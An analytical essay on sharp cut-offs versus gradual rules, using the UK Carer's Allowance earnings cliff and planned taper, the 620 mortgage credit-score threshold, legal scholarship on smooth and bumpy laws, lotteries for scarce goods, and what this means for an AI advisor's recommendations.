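Tens of thousands of carers ran up debts because they went over the limit without realising it. Some owed thousands of pounds, according to the BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report*. The Guardian found that courts had convicted hundreds of claimants of benefit fraud. The government asked Liz Sayce, a former charity head, to investigate, and in November 2025 it published her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* with its own response.

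Sayce put most of the blame on the system. The charity Contact summarises the findings in *Government to reassess Carer's Allowance overpayments*. Carers often knew there was a limit but had no way of telling whether they were over it. The department's rules for calculating earnings were complex and inconsistent, its guidance on averaging was flawed, and it was slow to act on earnings data from the tax authority. Each week of delay added about £86.45 to the debt. One carer, whose testimony from the review appears on the advice website Benefits and Work, owed £14,000, more than three years of allowance at the current rate.

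Averaging matters because the limit is weekly and many wages vary. Only 17% of recipients have any earnings, according to the Department for Work and Pensions, but two in five of those worked hours that changed from week to week. A carer who earns £180 one week and £220 the next averages £200, which is under the limit. If officials average her earnings, she keeps the full allowance. If they assess each week separately, she loses the allowance in 26 weeks of the year, a total of £2,247.70. With a £1 taper and no averaging, she would lose £416.

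The averaging period can matter as much as the decision to average. Suppose she earns £190 a week for eight weeks and then £215 a week for eight weeks. Over all 16 weeks her average is £202.50, and she keeps the allowance throughout. Over two eight-week periods, she is over the limit for all of the second and loses £691.60. In the call for evidence, carers were asked whether a fixed period would help, with eight and 16 weeks given as examples. At present officials choose a period to suit the pattern of each carer's earnings, which allows for individual circumstances but makes the result hard to predict.

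Carers also have to work out which earnings count. The limit applies after deductions for tax and some costs, including replacement care during working hours. Two carers with the same wage can therefore be on different sides of the limit, and a ruling on one expense can be worth £86.45 a week.

The government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations in whole or in part, and agreed that its averaging guidance had misstated the law from April 2015 to September 2025. On 13 April 2026 it began to reassess old cases. *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, says that the government will review over 200,000 cases, that perhaps 25,000 carers will have a debt reduced, cancelled or refunded, and that the exercise has £75 million in funding over three years.

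This remedy corrects only errors in how officials applied the cliff. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* states that carers whose overpayments had other causes fall outside the exercise, so someone with a steady wage £1 over the limit would still owe the full amount. Recovery also continued in the meantime. Benefits and Work counted 22,500 new overpayment notices between the review's publication and July 2026.

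### The planned taper

The government was still only exploring a taper when it responded to Sayce, but it committed to one the following autumn. HM Treasury's *Everyday fixes to make life easier for millions of Britons* (2026), published two days before the Budget of 28 October, announced that carers would lose £1 of allowance for each £1 earned above the limit, instead of losing the whole payment. The taper will start in the 2030–31 tax year, more than three years after the announcement. The minister Torsten Bell repeated the 2030 date in *Carers* (2026), a written answer to the UK Parliament on 1 December. Until then, carers who earn above the limit will still lose the whole payment.

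The delay is mostly because Carer's Allowance runs on two old IT systems that are slow to change, and the department expects a full rebuild to take several years. A taper would also require officials to know the exact weekly earnings of every carer in the band, rather than just whether they earn more than £204, so the department is looking at taking earnings automatically from tax records.

A £1 taper keeps the Treasury's headline promise that carers will no longer be worse off for earning more, but they won't be better off either. The effective marginal tax rate is 100% on earnings from £204 to £290.45, so total income stays at £290.45 throughout that range. A carer earning £204 who takes an extra shift worth £50 keeps none of it, and she loses money if she pays a bus fare to get there. To do better than she did at £204, she needs to earn more than £290.45, the same amount as under the cliff.

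The reform therefore protects carers from mistakes much better than it encourages them to work. It ends the penalty for going slightly over the limit and shrinks most of the debts that caused the scandal. Someone already earning £250, perhaps because her employer won't offer fewer hours, gains £40.45 a week. But the financial case for working more than 16 hours changes very little for a carer unless she gets Universal Credit. If she does, each pound she loses in allowance should be replaced by a pound of Universal Credit, and she would face the 55% rate instead.

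### What a gentler taper costs

A lower taper rate would let carers keep part of each extra pound they earn, but it would have to apply over a wider band of earnings. If the taper withdraws a share $t$ of each extra pound, an allowance of $A$ runs out after $A/t$ pounds. With $A$ = £86.45, the band is £86.45 wide at a rate of 100%, £157.18 at 55% and £345.80 at 25%. Lowering the rate therefore applies it to more people.

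The wider band also costs more. Suppose there are $n$ eligible carers at each pound of weekly earnings above the limit, and that nobody changes their hours. The extra spending per week is the area of a triangle,

$$\frac{n}{2} \times A \times \frac{A}{t} = \frac{nA^2}{2t}.$$

If there were 100 carers at each pound of earnings (an invented figure), the £1 taper would cost about £374,000 a week, or £19 million a year, and the 55p taper about £679,000 a week, or £35 million a year. The real costs depend on how many carers earn these amounts and how many would start claiming.

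The government could avoid the extra spending by starting the taper below £204. If carers' earnings are spread evenly, a 55p taper costs the same as the cliff when it begins at £125.41 and ends at £282.59. But a carer earning exactly £204 then gets £43.23 instead of £86.45. Any taper that breaks even on these assumptions halves her allowance, whatever its rate, because the band must extend equally far above and below the old limit. The money for carers above £204 comes from carers below it, who earn less.

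The call for evidence asked carers whether they would rather earn more before the allowance starts to fall and then lose it quickly, or start losing it sooner and more slowly. The announced design is close to the first option. It leaves no current recipient worse off, and it limits the public cost by withdrawing the allowance at a rate that few people would accept as an income tax.

An AI advisor cannot change these rules. Until 2030 it has to report the cliff as it stands, and a carer considering a 17th hour of work needs to know about the £86.45 they could lose.

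### Bunching

People who know where a cliff is can avoid it, so they gather on the favourable side. Economists call this *bunching* and the cliff a *notch*. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) measured bunching in tax records from Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, not just the part above the line. A taxpayer slightly over a cut-off, like a carer earning £205, therefore took home less than one slightly under it.

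They found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the cut-offs. They also found taxpayers in the dominated ranges, which would be empty if everyone knew the rules and could set their income at will. Most taxpayers who would have gained by leaving those ranges had stayed in them. Some presumably couldn't adjust their income, and others may not have known about the cut-off.

People who bunch at the limit give up work they might have wanted, and those who don't bunch pay the penalty. The clusters are also evidence about motive that a count of people over the limit would miss, because a carer who turns down a shift to stay at £204 doesn't appear in overpayment figures.

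A taper weakens bunching but may not end it. At a rate of 100%, earning £205 instead of £204 no longer leaves a carer worse off, but it doesn't leave them better off either, so they still have a reason to stop at £204. Bunching would also change the cost estimates above, which assume that carers' earnings are evenly spread. If many carers now earn just under the limit, a taper that starts below it would take money from more people than those estimates imply, so it could start somewhat higher and still break even.

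### The 620 cut-off in American mortgages

The best-known cut-off in American lending is a credit score of 620, on which the running example is based. It owes much of its influence to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and bundle them into securities for investors. In the mid-1990s they advised lenders to take particular care with borrowers below 620. Use of the cut-off then spread, including to loans that neither company would buy.

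Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used the 620 cutoff to investigate one suspected cause of the financial crisis. They studied subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) that lenders had sold to investors. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost identical, though those at 621 should be very slightly safer. If lenders had examined both with equal care, defaults would have fallen gradually across 620.

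Instead, loans just above 620 defaulted around 10% to 25% more often than loans just below. If 10% of loans at 619 defaulted, 11% to 12.5% would default at 621. The effect appeared only where a lender's own checks could make a difference, such as with borrowers who supplied little paperwork. Keys and colleagues concluded that loans above 620 were easier to sell, so lenders had less reason to find out whether the borrower could repay.

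Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but dispute the cause. They argue that lenders, following advice from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, examined applications more carefully when the score was below 620. Defaults would then jump at 620 whether or not lenders planned to sell the loans. If lenders were instead less careful above 620 because those loans were easier to sell, the share of loans sold should jump there too. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of loans in which defaults jumped but the share sold did not. This is hard to reconcile with the ease-of-sale explanation, though it doesn't show that selling loans had no effect on lenders' care.

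Their explanation also shows why a sensible institution might create a cliff. In an invented example, a thorough review costs a lender $300 and prevents average losses of $400 for an applicant with a score of 600, falling evenly to $200 at 640. The lender should review only applicants below 620. At 620 the review saves what it costs, so the lender has little reason to care exactly where the line falls or which side of it a nearby applicant lands on. It matters a great deal to the applicant, though, because a thorough review may uncover a reason to refuse her.

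Either way, the loans on the favourable side of the line were worse. A model trained on these mortgages could wrongly conclude that an applicant at 621 is riskier than one at 619, because the records cover only the loans that lenders made.

### A threshold on a different scale

Until November 2025, 620 was also a formal minimum credit score in Desktop Underwriter, the software that lenders use to check whether Fannie Mae will buy a loan. A single borrower needed a score of at least 620, and joint borrowers needed an average at or above that number. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced the end of both rules for new applications from 16 November. A "minimum credit risk standard" replaced them, based on the software's own assessment of how the borrower has handled credit.

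According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the old rule used the credit score only to decide whether a borrower could get that assessment. The assessment doesn't use credit scores. It uses details of the borrower's credit history, including trends over time and rent paid on time, together with facts such as savings, debts and the type of property. Fannie Mae gave this as a reason for removing the rule, and expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of loans that pass.

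So the cut-off moved to another scale. In the running example, suppose the lender estimates a 10% risk of default for someone with a credit score of 600 and no savings. It subtracts 0.05 percentage points for each extra point of credit score and 0.5 for each month of loan payments that the applicant has saved. It approves anyone whose estimated risk is 8% or less. An applicant without savings now needs a score of 640, one with two months' savings needs 620, and one with four months' savings needs 600.

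The applicant with two months' savings is still refused at a credit score of 619, where her estimated risk is 8.05%, and approved at 620. But the cutoff now depends on all the facts together, so a small fall in her savings can also lead to a refusal, just as a small fall in her credit score can.

The new threshold is still an improvement in one respect, because the lender no longer refuses a fairly safe borrower over one number. Under the old gate, the lender rejected an applicant with a score of 615 and four months' savings without calculating their risk, which is estimated at only 7.25%. In the previous section's terms, the lender has adopted a better similarity metric but kept the jump at the threshold.

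Basing the threshold on a company's private estimate makes the decision less open to borrowers. A borrower at 612 who knew about the 620 rule could see how far she had to go. Without a visible target, she has less opportunity to bunch just above the threshold, but it is also hard for her to tell whether she narrowly missed or was never close.

### Charging by tiers

Lenders can also soften a cut-off by charging borrowers with lower credit scores more instead of refusing them. Under this tiered pricing, each band of scores has its own rate or fee. Suppose the up-front fee on a $300,000 mortgage is 3% for scores from 620 to 639 and 2.5% for scores from 640 to 659. A borrower at 639 pays $1,500 more than one at 640, which is a far smaller cliff than being refused the mortgage.

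A sliding fee over the same range would fall by $75 for each point. The step between bands is 20 times as large because each band is 20 points wide and the fee changes only at the edges. Narrower bands mean smaller, more frequent steps. Since credit scores are whole numbers, bands one point wide are in practice a taper.

Bands have some advantages over a sliding fee. A lender can print them on one page, and a borrower can check that she has been charged correctly. A sliding fee also implies that the lender can tell the risk at 651 from the risk at 652, which it can't. But the same objection applies to the edges of the bands, where the lender charges $1,500 more for a one-point difference in score.

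Tiers still require a minimum score or a maximum risk. In this example, someone with a score of 619 falls below the lowest band. The lender could add lower bands with higher fees, but eventually the fee needed to cover expected losses would be so large that it made default more likely. Below that point, the lender would still refuse applicants.

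## Arguments for and against gradual recommendations

Tapers and sliding fees cost money to run, so an institution needs a reason to prefer them to a cut-off. The usual reason is an argument that Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, calls the Continuity Argument. Applied to recommendations, it has three steps:

1. What justifies a recommendation, such as need, risk or blame, usually varies by degrees.
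2. Outcomes should usually track what justifies them.
3. So outcomes should often vary by degrees.

The conclusion includes the word "often" because exceptions to the two premises add up. If each premise holds in 80% of cases and the exceptions are independent, both hold in 64% of cases, which is the figure Segev gives. At worst, when the exceptions never overlap, both hold in only 60%. The argument therefore creates a presumption in favour of gradual outcomes, but it isn't enough to prove that any particular threshold is wrong.

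### Smooth and bumpy laws

The legal scholar Adam Kolber is a leading advocate of the argument. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he calls a relationship smooth if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch, and bumpy if a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. His definition of smoothness is looser than the Lipschitz condition because it sets no numerical limit on how fast the output may change.

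Some American states lengthen the sentence of anyone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. Arkansas can add ten years. A seller 100 feet away faces the same addition as one 900 feet away, while one 1,001 feet away faces none. In reply to the common defense that the law has to draw a line somewhere, Kolber argues that it can draw more than one. A state could add a day in prison for each foot inside the zone, which comes to nearly three years beside the school and one day at 999 feet.

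Definitions of crimes can be bumpy too. Someone who uses reasonable force in self-defence goes free, while someone who uses slightly too much may spend years in prison. Kolber also describes Edmund Staples, a mathematician who rented an office above a bank, brought in drilling equipment and started drilling into the floor before giving up. He was criminally liable only if he had gone beyond preparing a burglary to attempting one. The court ruled that he had, without saying at what point his preparations became an attempt. He was sentenced only to probation, so judges can sometimes smooth out a bumpy law, though mandatory minimum sentences often stop them.

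Trials are also bumpy in how they treat doubt. A jury that is nearly certain of guilt but still has a reasonable doubt must acquit. Plea bargaining is smoother, since a defendant with a 50% chance of a ten-year sentence might accept five years. It isn't obvious which is better. Suppose a defendant deserves ten years if guilty and none if innocent, and is guilty with probability $p$. If the harm of a wrong sentence is proportional to the number of years by which it is wrong, a sentence of $s$ years has an expected harm of

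$$p(10 - s) + (1 - p)s.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the best sentence is either 0 or 10 years, except at $p = 0.5$, where all sentences do equally well. If harm grows with the square of the error instead, the best sentence is $10p$, which is five years when $p = 0.5$. Uncertainty therefore justifies a compromise only when combined with the judgment that one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

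### Real boundaries

Kolber's examples depend on the first premise, that blame varies by degrees, but many moral theories draw a sharp line between right and wrong. According to the standard version of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, the action with the best results is obligatory and one with slightly worse results is wrong. Segev points out that, on this view, reasonable force is right and slightly excessive force is wrong, which could justify a large difference in punishment.

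Segev defends the premise by adopting scalar consequentialism, which ranks actions from best to worst and doesn't divide them into right and wrong. Critics object that a ranking alone gives no guidance about what to do. Segev replies that it identifies the best action and how much better it is than each alternative, which is all the guidance a basic moral theory should give. He admits that few philosophers share this view. A lender doesn't need to accept it, though, because an applicant's chance of repaying is a matter of degree whichever moral theory is right.

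Luck is another possible source of boundaries. Kolber imagines two equally reckless drunk drivers, one of whom gets home safely while the other kills a skateboarder. Some people think the second driver deserves far more punishment. Kolber says this view is still smooth because it treats harm as an extra input. The driver would deserve less punishment if he had hit a dog, and still less if he had hit a street sign. Segev objects that two almost identical pieces of driving still get very different judgments. Both descriptions are accurate, because whether an outcome is gradual depends on which fact is varied. Punishment can change smoothly with the harm even if it differs sharply between two almost identical pieces of driving.

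Even when a boundary is sharp, a person's confidence about which side a case falls on can vary by degree. The legal scholar Leo Katz holds that consent is all-or-nothing, like putting a coin in a vending machine and pressing a button. Kolber takes no side on that, but notes that in a rape case the defendant's blame also depends on how confidently he believed that the other person had consented.

### The sorites paradox

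One grain of wheat is not a heap. If some number of grains is not a heap, adding one more doesn't make it a heap. It seems to follow that no number of grains is ever a heap. This is the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap, and Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, traces it to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BCE. If $S(n)$ means "$n$ grains are not a heap", the argument is

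$$S(1) \ \text{ and } \ \forall n\,\big(S(n) \to S(n+1)\big), \ \text{ so } \ \forall n\, S(n).$$

The same reasoning applies to credit. If an applicant with a score of 640 is creditworthy, and losing one point never makes a creditworthy applicant uncreditworthy, then an applicant with a score of 300 is creditworthy.

The first section used the same chain of small steps to prove that a yes/no recommendation must jump. That proof isn't paradoxical because, unlike the grain that makes a heap, the step that changes the answer can be found by running the advisor on all 41 versions of the application.

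Philosophers disagree about why. On the epistemic theory, there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. Dinis reports the objection that people don't use the word "heap" as if one grain could matter, and that the theory doesn't explain why the boundary would be at one number rather than another. On supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise. The statement that a borderline pile is a heap is then neither true nor false. But "some number of grains is not a heap, and one more grain makes it a heap" is true, although it isn't true of any particular number. Many-valued logics add truth values between true and false. Adding just one, "undefined", replaces one boundary with two, as when a lender refers its undecided cases to a human officer.

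The paradox shows that "one point never matters" can't be strictly true if the two ends of the scale differ. It doesn't show that there is no real difference between a grain and a heap, or between an applicant at 300 and one at 640. It also doesn't establish the first premise, because words like "creditworthy" have exact boundaries if the epistemic theory is right.

Vagueness is different from degree. A person's height is an exact quantity, even though the word "tall" is vague. Similarly, an advisor can base its recommendation on an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, without classifying her as "creditworthy" or not. The premise then rests on a measurable quantity, so it can be used without first solving the paradox.

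### What sharp rules do well

Defenders of cut-offs object to the second premise on the grounds that sharp rules are predictable, easy to apply and hard to evade by argument. Kolber accepts that smoothing the law has drawbacks. Courts must determine exactly where someone's conduct falls on a scale, people may have less warning of the penalty, and judges with more discretion have more room for bias. Some jumps are also unavoidable, such as the jump from no nights in prison to one, which is much larger than the jump from 999 nights to 1,000.

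Some of these costs come from replacing rules with case-by-case judgment, rather than from making outcomes gradual. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as "do not drive above 60 miles per hour", from a standard, such as "do not drive at an unsafe speed". The rule is easy to apply, but it penalizes some safe drivers, such as someone doing 65 on an empty road, and not some dangerous ones, such as someone doing 59 on a crowded, icy road. The standard targets unsafe driving more accurately but relies on a police officer's judgment. Either can carry a flat penalty or one that increases with the severity of the offense.

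| | Bumpy penalty | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 for any speed above 60 | $10 for each mile per hour above 60 |
| Standard | $100 for any unsafe speed | A fine that rises with the danger |

Predictability and protection from bias are reasons to choose the top row over the bottom one, but not the left column over the right. A driver can work out a fine of $10 per mile per hour in advance, and the taper planned for Carer's Allowance is as exact as the present cliff.

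Penalties that jump at a threshold require less measurement than gradual ones, because an official only has to find out which side of the line a case is on. An AI advisor that scores every case has already done some of the extra measurement a gradual rule needs. But if someone has to verify the facts behind the score, a gradual rule requires more precise checks on more people.

A sharp cut-off can lead to fewer disputes than a gradual rule or to more, depending on what a dispute costs. Suppose there is one applicant at each credit score from 600 to 639, and each can gain five points by disputing an entry in her credit record. With a cut-off at 620, only the five applicants from 615 to 619 would gain a loan by disputing. If the chance of approval instead rises evenly from zero to one over the 40 points, a dispute raises nearly everyone's chance by 12.5 percentage points. Those five would dispute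 under the cut-off whether a dispute costs a tenth or a fifth of what the loan is worth. Under the gradual rule, nearly everyone would dispute at a tenth and nobody would at a fifth.

Lawmakers can also put a line in the wrong place. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, argues that this matters less under a smooth rule, where a small error in the line causes only a small error in the outcome. This holds for each person, but the total loss can be the same. Suppose the right cut-off is 620 and the lender uses 625. Five applicants wrongly lose a whole loan. If the lender instead uses a gradual rule and sets its 40-point climb five points too high, about 40 applicants lose up to an eighth of a loan each, which again adds up to five loans. When the lender can vary the size of the loan, spreading the loss is an improvement if one large loss is worse than eight small ones. If the climb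 is only in the *chance* of a loan, an average of five applicants still wrongly lose a whole loan.

Segev argues that the practical reasons for a bumpy law are moral reasons of the same kind as the fairness reasons against it, because money that a court spends on measuring distances could prevent suffering elsewhere. He therefore rejects Kolber's description of bumpy outcomes as "rounding error", since choosing a bumpy law isn't an error if it does more good overall. Segev concludes that nobody has enough evidence to say whether the law as a whole is too bumpy or too smooth. That is a good reason to judge rules one at a time, since evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of a single rule is easier to get.

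### Cases that nobody can rank

Even if both premises are true, gradual outcomes require someone to rank cases. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, argue that the disputed cases in the middle generally cannot be ranked, and that courts are therefore right to treat a case as either self-defence or not.

One example, from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, is the word "crowd". Group A is a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park. Group B is six people packed together, shouting outside a government building. Both are borderline crowds, and neither seems to be more of a crowd than the other. Group C is like B but has seven people, so it is more of a crowd than B. If A and B were crowds to exactly the same degree, C would also be more of a crowd than A, but it doesn't seem to be. Size and density both matter, and there is no agreed way to combine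 them.

Negligent actions can also be ranked in more than one way. Under one common legal test, an action is negligent if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose one driver's action has an expected harm of $1,000 and a benefit of $900, and another's has a harm of $300 and a benefit of $50. The first is worse by total harm, but the second is worse by the amount that harm exceeds benefit, which is $250 compared with $100. Katz and Sandroni see merit in both rankings, and in others.

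Their hiring example shows why people might prefer extremes. A committee with about six vacancies interviews 100 candidates. It unanimously approves three, unanimously rejects 90 and disagrees about seven. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences, shows that any method of ranking those seven will violate some plausible principle. The committee can defend hiring three or ten much more easily than any number in between.

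Katz and Sandroni's legal example is *Bush v. Canfield* (1818), with simplified figures. A buyer paid $5,000 in advance for $10,000 worth of cotton. By the delivery date the cotton was worth only $7,000, and the seller failed to deliver. The buyer wanted his $5,000 back. The seller offered $2,000, which would have let the buyer get the cotton elsewhere for the $10,000 he had agreed to pay. Had they settled out of court, they might have split the difference at $3,500. The court awarded the buyer the full $5,000. Katz and Sandroni think most people would also expect the right answer to be either $2,000 or $5,000, even if they couldn't say which.

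Kolber rejects the view that attempts to make the law less all-or-nothing are bound to fail. He cites the move from contributory to comparative negligence as one success. Under contributory negligence, an accident victim who was even slightly at fault could get nothing, whereas under comparative negligence courts reduce the compensation in line with the victim's share of the fault. Judges and juries thus already put degrees of negligence on a single scale, though Katz and Sandroni could reply that the scale has no principled basis.

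A more general problem with Katz and Sandroni's argument is that yes/no decisions also rank cases. A court that calls group A a crowd and group B not a crowd has treated A as more of a crowd, so being unable to rank the two groups is as much a problem for yes/no decisions as for gradual ones. Near a threshold, the comparison that matters is often between cases that differ in one fact. Katz and Sandroni accept that seven people in a tight group are more of a crowd than six. Similarly, an applicant at 620 is a slightly better risk than the same applicant at 619. Their argument is a stronger objection to measuring the distance between very different cases, such as an applicant with high debts and one with a low income.

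### One kidney and two patients

When a good can't be divided, as with a kidney, only people's chances of getting it can vary by degrees. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that these chances often should vary in this way. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason of fairness for a particular person to get something.

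Suppose one patient would survive a kidney transplant with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, although her claim is only slightly weaker. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims, which here gives the patients a 51% and a 49% chance of getting it. He regards the loser's chance as a partial substitute for the kidney.

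The lottery saves only slightly fewer lives in this case. If the patient who doesn't get the kidney dies, giving it to the stronger candidate saves 0.51 lives on average, and the lottery saves $0.51^2 + 0.49^2 = 0.5002$, about 0.01 fewer.

Jain and colleagues adapt an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. If the survival probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, it would be very unfair for the second patient to win the lottery. Yet the lottery has the same average loss in survival probability, because $0.99 - (0.99^2 + 0.01^2)$ is also 0.0098. The objection must therefore be about the rare case in which the second patient wins, and someone who would almost certainly have lived dies for practically no benefit to anyone else.

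For this reason, Jain and colleagues propose randomising only near the margin. They tested the idea on 2003 Swiss data about unemployed people, for a hypothetical support programme with places for a quarter of them. The aim was to reach people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Giving places automatically to the top 12.5% and filling the rest by a weighted lottery among the next 25% lowered this success rate by just 0.8%.

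The lottery shrinks the jump but doesn't remove it. Someone just above the automatic cut-off is certain of a place, while someone just below has roughly an even chance. A similar drop occurs at the bottom of the lottery band. To avoid both, the chance would have to rise gradually from 0 at the bottom of the band to 1 at the top.

Another of their methods comes closer to this. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on a different random half of the training data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place automatically. A lottery allocated the remaining places among the other people whom at least one version had ranked there, weighting each person by the share of versions that did so. For one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising the same number of places around the cut-off lowered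 it to 63.7%.

### Is a lottery arbitrary?

A patient who loses out may complain that nothing about her explains why. The reply is that a cut-off can be just as arbitrary when the difference between two people is smaller than the measurement error. Suppose a credit score measures reliability with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. If a lender knows only that two applicants scored 619 and 620, the chance that the second is really more reliable is 53%, so a cut-off at 620 separates them only slightly better than a coin toss would. For scores of 610 and 630, the chance is 92%.

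It is still slightly better, so the reply shows that the lottery is no worse than the cut-off but gives no reason to prefer it. Jain and colleagues give a reason that applies when decisions are repeated. If three lenders use the same model and the same cut-off, all three refuse the applicant who scores 619. If each lender instead approves her with a probability of 0.49 and draws separately, the chance that all three refuse her is only 13%. This concern is realistic because over 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools.

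Separate draws also let applicants retry until they are approved. An applicant who can submit the same case to *one* lender three times has an 87% chance of at least one approval. A lottery for borderline cases therefore needs a record of each person's draw, and an AI advisor that generates a new answer each time the prompt is rerun doesn't keep such a record.

Accidental randomness is not a substitute either. Judges often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases, but Jain and colleagues point out that nothing makes this variation follow the strength of people's claims. The random variation in a language model's answers has the same problem, unless the model's probabilities happen to vary with the strength of those claims.

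The argument for lotteries applies only where people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues oppose randomising criminal verdicts because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on her own case, not a comparison with others. A lender with enough money for every good applicant is in a similar position, so the case for a lottery is weaker for loans than for scarce donor kidneys.

### Buridan's principle

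Sharp decisions near a threshold can also take a long time, as with the donkey between two bales of hay in the first section. Lamport calls this Buridan's principle and states that a choice between separate options, based on a continuously varying input, can't be guaranteed within any fixed time.

To prove this, suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and let $A_t(x)$ be the position at time $t$ of a donkey that started at $x$. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. If $A_t(x)$ depends continuously on $x$, it must take every value between 0 and 1, so for some starting point the donkey is exactly halfway between the bales at time $t$. By continuity, donkeys that start close enough to that point are also still between the bales. This is true for every $t$, including times longer than a donkey can survive without food.

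The proof assumes a continuous range of inputs, a mechanism whose state depends continuously on where it started, at least two separate outcomes that both occur, and a deadline. It makes no assumption about the donkey's intelligence. Lamport argues that random noise doesn't help, because a vibration is as likely to keep a ball balanced on a knife edge as to knock it off. Removing the deadline does help, but isn't always possible. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake and then take as long as he likes to choose a side, but a driver deciding whether to cross a railway line ahead of a train can't postpone the choice.

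Computer engineers ran into this problem when one device had to read a signal that another was still changing. The circuit could get stuck at a voltage between those for 0 and 1. They couldn't eliminate the risk, but they could make it negligible by waiting slightly longer, because the probability that a well-designed circuit is still stuck falls exponentially with time. This is consistent with the principle, which implies only that long delays are possible.

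An AI advisor that reads credit scores as whole numbers still has the jump described in the first section, but it avoids the delay because each step of its computation starts from bits that have already settled at 0 or 1. If the input came from a physical sensor, such as a blood pressure monitor, the circuit that converts the reading into digits could still be delayed.

Lamport's other way to avoid the problem is to drop the requirement to choose between separate options. Someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each.

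### Advice and verdicts

An advisor can usually give mixed advice even when the decision itself is all or nothing. A bank must approve or refuse a loan, and a surgeon must give a kidney to one patient. But an advisor can tell two loan applicants with scores of 619 and 620 that their cases are nearly even, with the first leaning slightly towards refusal and the second slightly towards approval, so most of what they hear is the same even though the recommendation changes.

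Several of the objections to gradual outcomes are weaker when the outcome is an advisor's recommendation. Words are not scarce, so the advisor can state a 49% chance without a lottery. It can also follow Segev's scalar approach by saying which option is best and by how much, which matters to someone deciding whether to apply now or wait a few months. Where Katz and Sandroni are right that cases can't be ranked, the advisor can describe the considerations on each side without combining them into one number.

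An advisor that gives only a label may not know enough to choose it well. Kolber asks readers to imagine 100 women lined up by height and decide where "tall" begins. If readers don't know what the label is for, one might pick the tallest 10% and another the tallest 40%. American jurors face this problem when they choose between manslaughter and murder based on how reckless a killing was, usually without knowing the sentence for either. Kolber suggests telling them, for example, that manslaughter carries up to ten years and murder at least eleven, so they can consider which range the conduct deserves.

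An AI advisor that must say whether an applicant is "high risk" can't choose a sensible threshold unless it knows what the lender does with high-risk applicants. If it reports its estimate of the risk instead, someone who knows the consequences can set the threshold.

Graded language can still contain a hidden threshold. If an advisor calls a 51% chance of approval "likely" and a 49% chance "unlikely", two applicants with almost identical cases get opposite answers. The advisor can avoid this by giving the percentages.

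## Telling a justified jump from an unjustified one

Percentages let an advisor change its advice gradually, but some advice should change abruptly. A carer about to earn a penny over the £204 weekly earnings limit for Carer's Allowance needs to hear that she would lose the whole £86.45 weekly payment, not just that she is close to the limit.

A sudden change in advice can have three sources. The consequences may jump, because a law or contract attaches a large gain or loss to a small change in the facts. The underlying risk may jump, so that people on one side of a threshold are in much more danger than people on the other. Or the advice may jump even though neither the consequences nor the risk changes much, which is the only one of the three that is a fault in the advisor.

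To make this precise, let $V(x)$ be the expected benefit of choosing option A over option B for someone with facts $x$:

$$V(x) = \sum_{o} \big[P(o \mid A, x) - P(o \mid B, x)\big]\, u(o, x).$$

$P$ is the probability of each outcome $o$ under each option, and $u$ is what that outcome is worth. A legal cliff makes $u$ jump, and a sudden change in risk makes $P$ jump. If $P$ and $u$ are both continuous, so is $V$, and nothing in the person's situation explains an abrupt change in how strongly the advisor favours one option.

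A yes/no recommendation still has to switch somewhere, and it should switch where $V = 0$. The options are equally good there, so people close to that point lose almost nothing by getting the wrong answer. The lender in the first section earned €1,000 on a repaid loan and lost €4,000 on an unpaid one, so it broke even at an 80% chance of repayment. If it approved only applicants above 90%, it would forgo nearly €500 on average for each applicant just below that cutoff.

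### A carer, a drug dose and a birthday

Suppose a carer asks whether to work an extra hour a week for £12.71. Ignoring other benefits and tax on the allowance, she gains £12.71 if she earns £191.29 a week or less. If she earns between £191.30 and £204, the extra hour takes her over £204, so she loses the allowance and ends up £73.74 worse off. If she already earns more than £204, she has no allowance to lose and gains £12.71 again. An advisor would be wrong to smooth either of these changes in the right answer.

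The advice should soften if she doesn't know exactly what she earns. If her best estimate is £199 and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £5, she has a 16% chance of being over the limit and an expected loss of £13.72. Both figures rise gradually as the estimate rises, even though the rule changes abruptly at the limit.

A steep risk can look like a jump when it isn't one. Take an invented drug that causes serious poisoning at a dose of $d$ milligrams with probability

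$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-100)/2}}.$$

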